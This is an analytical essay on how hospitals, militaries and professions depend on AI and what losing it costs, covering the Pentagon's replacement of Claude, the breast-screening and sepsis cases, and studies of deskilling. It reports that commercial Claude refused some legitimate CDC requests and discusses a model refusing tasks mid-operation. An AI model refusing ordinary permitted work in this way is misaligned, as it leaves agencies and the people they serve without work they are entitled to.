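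Some managers want fewer radiologists. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed, with large savings. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. The numbers so far support Brunner, since the US has more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace them.

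Job cuts have come first to staff with less protection. In May 2026, Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx, told 12 nurses that it would eliminate their jobs. They worked in utilization review, checking patients' files to show insurers that care is necessary. Their union, NYSNA, says that AI software from Datavant is replacing them, and its *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) asks the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review. The Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. One of the nurses said that managers had denied it was AI, though Datavant's website calls it an AI platform.

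The software seems to have started as a stopgap. In The Real News' *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them*, Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, says the nurses expected to use it only for the backlog from their strike earlier in the year. When caseloads returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it, and a few months later they lost their jobs. If Montefiore lost the software now, it would have to rebuild a department whose members had decades of experience.

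Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is phasing out dozens of technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, calls the replacement AI, but the hospital describes it only as new "patient monitoring technology" that sends data directly to caregivers, so it may be ordinary automation. Either way, if the new system fails, nurses with other duties will have to watch the monitors.

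### A sepsis model that missed most cases

The best-known silent failure of AI in hospitals involved a model that the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

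The area under the curve for Epic's sepsis model was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At the alert level that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only about one in eight had sepsis.

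The AI itself failed in this case, though it was a fairly simple statistical model. Sánchez notes that routine use had not revealed the problem. A nurse can see that one alert is wrong, but seeing that the model as a whole is weak requires comparing thousands of scores with what happened to the patients.

A hospital might even have saved staff time by switching the model off. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 6,128 false alarms, they lost about 1,000 hours. Switching it off would have been much more dangerous in a hospital that trusted the model enough to cut its regular checks on patients. Wong and colleagues did not report that any hospital had done so.

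### Two outages that were not failures of AI

No hospital system has yet reported losing an important AI service for weeks. The nearest evidence comes from two cyberattacks in 2024 on companies that served many hospitals. Neither was a failure of AI, but both show how much care can stop when a hospital loses a service it buys from another company.

Synnovis runs laboratories that test blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Ransomware disabled most of its computer systems on 3 June 2024. The two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. Laboratories could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so surgeons relied on type O, which is safe for most people, and the national blood service appealed for more donors. In 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed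 that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

After the Synnovis attack, the hospitals still had their surgeons, beds and operating theatres, but surgeons could not do the laboratories' work. If hospitals lost an AI that reads mammograms, radiologists could read them instead, provided there were enough radiologists. The closer an AI service comes to being the only way to get a task done, as the laboratories were, the more its loss would resemble the Synnovis attack.

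Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, disconnected its systems after a cyberattack on 21 February 2024. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March. Of these, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. About 60% expected to need two weeks to three months to return to normal after Change Healthcare had fully restored its service.

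The hospitals were reporting their own losses while pressing the government for help, so the survey may overstate the harm. It still suggests that paperwork deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of medical AI. The nurses at Montefiore did closely related work, and if software took over that work in many hospitals and then failed, patients could wait for operations their doctors had already ordered.

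### Is the benefit worth the exposure?

The MASAI trial's results suggest that a breast-screening service that sees 100,000 women a year would find about 140 more cancers annually with AI than without it. Detection also rose in everyday use. In Germany it rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a study of 463,094 women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and in the Danish programme it rose from 7.0 to 8.2. The Danish figures compare different periods, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. For example, the share of women called back fell from 3.09% to 2.46% after AI was introduced, but according to Vejborg's figures it had been 2.5% in the previous round, before the programme had any AI.

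Suppose the same service cuts its staff to match and then loses the AI for six months. It can double-read mammograms for only 27,900 of the 50,000 women due for screening, so the other 22,100 have to wait. At 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about 110 would be diagnosed late. That is fewer than the extra cancers found in one year of using AI, so by this measure the service should adopt AI even if it expects to lose it for six months every few years.

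The comparison is less favourable if many of the 140 extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancers, which are more likely to be dangerous, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000 women in MASAI, or 21 a year in this example, and that fall could be due to chance. If 21 is the better measure of the benefit, five years of use would roughly balance one six-month loss. The backlog would also outlast the withdrawal, because a service with just enough staff for its normal work has nobody to catch up on 22,100 mammograms.

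But a health service can detect most of the extra cancers that AI finds, and avoid most of the exposure, if it keeps its radiologists. The Swedish and Danish services gave theirs other work when they used AI, so they have people to call back if it is withdrawn. A hospital that does this saves no salaries, which makes AI look less profitable. Britain's EDITH trial, which will include 660,000 women, plans to compare the cost of two human readers with the cost of using AI as the second reader or for triage, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. If that comparison leaves out the cost of keeping enough readers for an outage, it will make AI look cheaper than it is.

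The choice will become harder if AI can read mammograms alone. In an earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers and called back 1,629 women, while AI alone found 246 and would have called back 861. Karin Dembrower, who leads breast radiology at the Stockholm hospital, says that attention is now turning to this option. But in a Danish simulation with an older version of a different system, false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. If AI-only reading works, radiologists would not need to look at most mammograms. A service that then let its readers go could not return to human reading by multiplying their hours by 1.79. It would first have to hire or train new staff.

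## How hard is it for armed forces to give up an AI system?

The US military took about seven months to replace one AI model with others, although rival companies were ready to supply theirs from the first day. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered the government to stop using Claude, a family of language models made by the American company Anthropic, and gave the Pentagon six months to remove it. Unlike the cyberattacks on carmakers and hospitals, this case concerns AI itself. Claude still worked, but the military's own government ordered its withdrawal.

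### What the military used Claude for

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), said it was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Claude was also one of the tools in the Maven Smart System, a command platform that US forces use in many of their targeting operations. Maven collects data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools turn it into recommendations about targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but the data analytics company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The project had lost a supplier before. Google, its main industry partner at the launch in 2017, left a year later after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took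 over the contract.

### A dispute over two limits

Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that its AI model, Claude, was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

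The Pentagon argued that the law should limit what the armed forces do, and that a company should not add limits of its own. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that there were large grey areas around the two forbidden uses and that negotiating them case by case was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officers could phone the company during an operation to ask for an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) agrees with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders face too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses.

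On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

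Anthropic sued under two laws, with different results. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, but said the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to resume using Claude.

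### Seven months to change models

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported, but putting them to use took much longer. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

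An internal memorandum of 5 March gave the military 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

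Other accounts suggest that the change went less smoothly. The Pentagon said in early October that it had stopped using Claude, but sources told the BBC that the model had still been in Maven the week before. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago", unless only part of Maven had switched. Toh and Mullins doubted in late October that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the news reports they link to on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March. Michael and Sankar both had an interest in calling the change a success. As evidence, Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, which is encouraging but is not a test result.

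Much of the delay probably came from testing and engineering. Before anyone uses a new model in operations, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it on realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Contractors had also built Claude into their products, and each of those needed changing. Security vetting can take even longer. Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months, so a supplier that had not begun vetting could not have replaced it by September.

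Seven months may be a good result, because the Pentagon had money, several rival models of similar quality, and a phase-out period that it set itself and could overrun. Claude kept running while engineers installed the replacements, so the switch could have happened without any drop in service. A state that rented a model over the internet from a foreign company might lose access without notice.

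Some civilian agencies cut Claude off much faster. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The court record does not measure what those agencies lost, but if their work carried on at an acceptable level, they used Claude without depending on it. Some projects at the National Nuclear Security Administration stopped because it told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. The health department told staff on 2 March, three days after the order, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An organisation that kept a list of where it used AI could have skipped that step.

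### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael justified the label in a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, so if an officer had ignored them, Claude would have kept running and a legal dispute would have followed.

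The appeals court's majority still gave weight to what it called the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. The two views are easier to reconcile if they concern different risks. No one at Anthropic could interrupt Claude during an operation, but a model can refuse a task because of how its developers trained it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A refusal during an air campaign would matter far more. Testing can find many refusals in advance, but changing suppliers does not remove the risk, because any supplier's model could refuse.

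A supplier has more power over the next model than over the one it has already delivered. A military that falls out with its supplier can keep the old model, which doesn't wear out, but it won't receive a better one. An old model might be good enough for summarising reports for years, but it would be a serious handicap against an opponent with a newer one. Michael says the lead among AI companies changes every month, perhaps every week.

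### Could the staff have worked with no AI at all?

The Pentagon's migration replaced one AI with another, so it doesn't show how hard it is for armed forces to give up an AI system without a replacement. That depends on how many people still know how to do the work themselves and have time for it.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. These are a supplier's figures for its own product, and Sankar offered no study to support them. If they are accurate, the work has fallen from about 4,000 hours (50 people for two 40-hour weeks) to four, a thousandfold reduction.

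If the military lost the AI but still had all 50 planners, each such plan would again take two weeks. With ten planners it would take ten weeks, and with one almost two years. Breast-screening services face the same problem on a much smaller scale, because AI cut the work of reading mammograms by less than half in the Swedish trial.

Planning strikes this fast also makes silent failures harder to catch. One person who plans 1,000 strikes in four hours has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little time to check a target, so any real check has to happen at another stage. Sankar describes targeting as a process in which AI does not pick the targets. If that is accurate, people at those other stages can catch a wrong recommendation, and a military that also gave their work to AI to gain speed would lose that protection.

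Office work at the Pentagon seems much less dependent on AI so far. Vincent spoke to officials who use GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work. One official can do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, work that takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil can't yet run agents or work inside an email inbox. That official would lose little if GenAI.mil closed. Another has told staff not to bring in any work that they haven't put through AI at least once. The order is meant to teach a new skill, and for now those staff presumably still know how to write documents themselves.

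A military could find out how hard it would be to give up an AI system by having a planning team work without AI for a week and counting the team's finished plans and errors. Some navies similarly still train officers to navigate by the stars in case satellite signals fail.

### Why refusing AI is difficult

Even a government that disliked depending on AI might feel unable to avoid it. If one side plans its strikes in four hours and the other in two weeks, the slower side will often aim at places its enemy has already left. Each side can then see good reason to adopt AI because the other might, even if both would be safer if they planned more slowly.

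The same pressure exists in computer security, where there is more public evidence. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. Suppose an attacker with AI can reach the important files 20 minutes after breaking in, but even a skilled analyst needs an hour to investigate an alarm. The analyst will be too late, so the defender will want software that can respond by itself.

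The US government's own conduct suggests how hard it is to stop using Anthropic's models. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive security work. Ten days later, Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. News reports cited by the district court said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos around that time. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

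But the case for depending on AI defence is weaker than the case for using it. The British agency said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Installing updates promptly and dividing a network into zones, as the Co-op had done, work at any hour without AI monitoring. These measures may be less effective against future attackers who find many unknown flaws.

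The harm from losing an AI system also depends on how the defender used it. If a model finds a flaw in a water company's software and engineers repair it, the repair remains after the model is gone, whereas a model that monitors the network and blocks intruders protects it only while running. A government worried about losing access could therefore use AI heavily to find and fix flaws, and keep human analysts for live monitoring wherever they are fast enough.

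### Several suppliers, or more expertise in government?

Michael says the Pentagon was wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", and would have been wrong even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The military now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with published models that anyone can run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Sankar, people who build applications on Palantir's software choose among these models.

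A second supplier shortens the time needed to replace an AI system only if its model is already installed and tested. A signed contract was not enough in March. Keeping spare models ready costs money every year because staff have to test each new version and learn how each model behaves.

Several suppliers can also fail together if they all run on the same platform. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the platform has a 2% chance. With one supplier, the chance of losing the service is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or 11.8%. With three suppliers that otherwise fail independently, it falls to 2.1%. Almost all of that comes from the platform, so a fourth supplier would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

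AI companies are not fully independent of one another either, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, who may object to the same things. Pressure from its staff led Google to leave Maven in 2018. According to Scientific American, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, after protests inside and outside the company, quickly added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to court filings listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*.

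Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, not only buy from more suppliers. They trace the problem to the decades after the 1970s, when the government gave up much of its ability to develop weapons, maintain systems and manage what it bought. Officials expected competition to lower costs, but the defence industry shrank to a few dominant firms and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins think the military now rents AI that it has little capacity to check. They would start with the systems for the data that models learn from and turn into intelligence, and they accept that this would be slow and expensive at first.

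Toh and Mullins would have the military keep buying commercial technology, but hire people to maintain its data and judge what suppliers deliver. One objection is that the government pays far less than AI companies and would probably end up with worse models if it built its own, but they don't propose that it do so. The staff they want would also have the knowledge a military needs to switch models. Without such staff, a military that buys from several companies still relies on a contractor to tell it which model works.

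For the Pentagon, that contractor would often be Palantir. Palantir has an interest in making it easy to switch between models, which Sankar says has driven the company's commercial growth. It doesn't have the same interest in making Maven itself easy to replace. If the Pentagon fell out with Palantir as it did with Anthropic, a choice of models would be little help, because the Pentagon would need a new platform to run them on and people who understood the data inside the old one.

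## Do people lose the skills that AI takes over?

People can lose skills that a machine takes over, but the evidence that AI causes such losses is still limited. Two studies of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies had different results, and the main 2026 experiments on learning gave people an AI for 35 minutes at most. Newcomers who never learn a skill may be the greater worry, because they would have to start from the beginning rather than practise something they once knew.

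A state's fallback capacity depends partly on whether people keep their skills. A hospital that still employs all its radiologists has a poor fallback if they can no longer read scans without AI.

### How automation weakens skills

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of the ways people can lose skills to automation. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators then spend most of their time watching and take over only when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual but have had less practice.

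Skills decay without use. For example, a practised operator can raise the temperature of a tank smoothly with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the temperature swinging. An expert who has only watched an automated process for years may do the same, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or clumsy control is causing the swings. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

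Operators who only watch an automated process also lose track of what it is doing, even if their skills are intact. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time. Occasional practice can't prevent this, because operators lose track again whenever they go back to watching.

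Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller may keep opening the inlet valve wider, so the level looks normal until the valve is fully open.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes harm while the machine is running, so it matters most when the machine fails silently, whereas lost skill matters most when the machine is down or has been withdrawn. Sánchez reviewed experiments in which doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Physicians trained in AI literacy still followed bad advice. This evidence comes from single studies or weak designs, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in ordinary hospital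 work.

Never-skilling affects people who train after the machine arrives. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a related risk, mis-skilling, in which doctors learn an AI's mistakes. These doctors might keep making the mistakes after the hospital withdrew the AI.

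Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely take control. But the paper is an argument based on earlier research, with no new experiment, so it can't show how much skill people lose or how fast.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, though not with AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged about 17,800 hours of flying time. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer) switched off.

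The pilots could still fly by hand. As they approached the airport area with the flight director and automatic throttle off, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 attempts, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and chance could explain the difference. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed their assigned speed in 2 of 32 attempts with both aids off, compared with 12 of 32 with both still on. Some errors after a partial failure may therefore come from working with the remaining automation rather than from lost skill.

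The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the computer that normally manages the route, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and six then flew the wrong heading. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation. They could still operate the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

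The researchers also fed the pilots false instrument readings and disabled the system that would have warned them. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 followed it anyway until they were more than 300 feet off course vertically. Pilots who said they practised such problems in their regular training did no better than the others.

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so they could not show that automation caused the errors. They did find that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and that pilots' thoughts wandered more when the computer was navigating. This fits Bainbridge's account of watching, although less careful pilots might both let their thoughts wander more and navigate worse. The researchers also warned that hand-flying skills might not last as well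 in pilots who never mastered them.

AI often takes over work such as reading scans or planning deliveries, which is more like navigating than steering. If people who lose access to AI are affected as the pilots were, they may still know how to operate their equipment but struggle to decide what to do with it.

Some accountants have also lost skills after relying on software without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of a group who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to a real withdrawal than a simulator test is, because the accountants had to carry on with their jobs.

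### Two studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of about 6 percentage points (95%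 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues also expressed the change as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no change. The odds of finding an adenoma were 226 to 569 before the AI arrived and 145 to 503 afterwards. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives 0.73. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they put the ratio at 0.69.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found growths in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies. The table compares the results for experienced doctors.

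| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 19, each with more than 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6, each with more than 1,000 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| Timing of the later examinations | Days without AI, while doctors still used it on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp that looked at least 5 mm wide |
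| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Chance alone could account for the gap between the Polish and Norwegian results. Both confidence intervals include every odds ratio from 0.76 to 0.89. A true value of 0.8, for example, would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to about 24%. Dividing the Polish ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74, with an approximate confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.03, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The comparison is rough because only the Polish ratio is adjusted for differences between patients.

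The teams also counted different things. The Norwegian team counted polyps, which are growths of any kind, including adenomas, and its doctors judged their size by eye. If using AI made doctors less alert only to tiny growths, the Norwegian measure would not show the change. This is plausible because the extra adenomas found with AI in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews were mostly small. The Polish doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. So even if the loss of skill is real, it might harm patients less than the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% suggests.

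Timing may also explain part of the difference, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' skill may dip while they use AI and return after it is gone. In that case, a hospital that lost its AI would perform worst at first, then improve as its doctors readjusted. Neither team tracked doctors week by week after they lost AI, so nobody knows how long the dip would last.

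The Norwegian doctors may also have relied less on the AI, which would have made them less likely to lose their skills. The AI did not raise the experienced group's detection rate, and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing.

The fall in detection in Poland may have had other causes. The endoscopists performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, not counting the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also questions whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the researchers did not report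 how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared among most of the endoscopists and was larger at centres with higher starting rates. They saw its breadth as evidence of a real change in behaviour. But chance could explain the larger falls, because a centre that had a few unusually good months before the AI arrived would tend to fall back anyway. In Norway, six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed the same.

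### Learning with an AI at hand

Professional training takes years, so researchers have mostly tested how AI affects learning on much shorter tasks. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to write code with Trio, a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

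The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result. Anthropic reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers who worked by hand made more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. A country would need people who can find errors in code to catch AI-written software that fails without any obvious sign.

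The engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. The twelve who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%. Another twelve, who asked for explanations or worked from its answers to general questions, averaged at least 65%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more with any tool.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment therefore shows how AI can stop trained people from learning something new, and is weaker evidence about beginners learning a profession. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar point about doctors, who may have long experience in general but little with a particular illness.

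Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested simpler skills on more people in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 participants for three experiments and analysed results from 1,058. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some had an AI that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more questions alone. The table shows how they did on those questions.

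| Experiment | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipped questions in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

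People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the participants more likely missed some practice or found the work more tiresome after watching a machine do it instantly. They also received the same pay whether or not they tried, while a nurse in an emergency has much stronger reasons to keep going. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may fade within hours, or it may build up over years of daily use, which would matter much more.

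AI need not prevent learning. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. In their own second experiment, people who asked the AI for hints did about as well afterwards as people who never had it.

Results from trainee endoscopists are even more encouraging. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found growths in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. But they gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which could hide some loss of skill. Three also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better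 work later, but it covered only six endoscopists.

The type of help AI gave may explain why these trainees did better than the software engineers. AI in colonoscopy points to a growth, but the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is, whereas a chatbot can supply a finished answer that the user never needs to understand. Bainbridge argued that people build working knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and the trainees were still doing both.

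### From individual skill to a country's recovery

None of these studies measured whether a country could restore a service after losing AI. Skill loss would make recovery harder only if a lack of skill were what limited it. In the breast-screening example, every remaining radiologist could still read a mammogram, but together they had too few hours to read them all, so refresher courses would not have helped.

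Losing a skill would also matter only if relearning it took longer than the service could be delayed. Endoscopists might need a few weeks of practice to regain their old detection rate, and a hospital could postpone routine examinations meanwhile. An electricity control room can't postpone demand, so even a brief loss of skill there could cause blackouts if the older automation had also been removed.

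The loss of skills would also have to be widespread, because otherwise hospitals that had kept their skills could lend staff to the others and teach theirs. Retired staff or specialists from abroad might help a little, but a country can't count on foreign help if its neighbours lose the same AI at the same time.

Even then, a government would not need to preserve every skill. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, and most countries accept that. The skills worth protecting are those whose loss would leave an essential service below an acceptable level for longer than the public could tolerate.

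Never-skilling would reduce a country's fallback capacity more slowly than deskilling, but possibly much further. In a profession where people work for 40 years, one in 40 retires each year. If veterans who use AI kept 90% of their unaided ability, and newcomers who trained with it reached only 30% of the veterans' original level, the profession's unaided capacity would soon drop to 90% of its old level. It would then fall to 75% after ten years and 60% after twenty as newcomers replaced veterans. In a job that people leave after ten years, it would fall to 30% within a decade.

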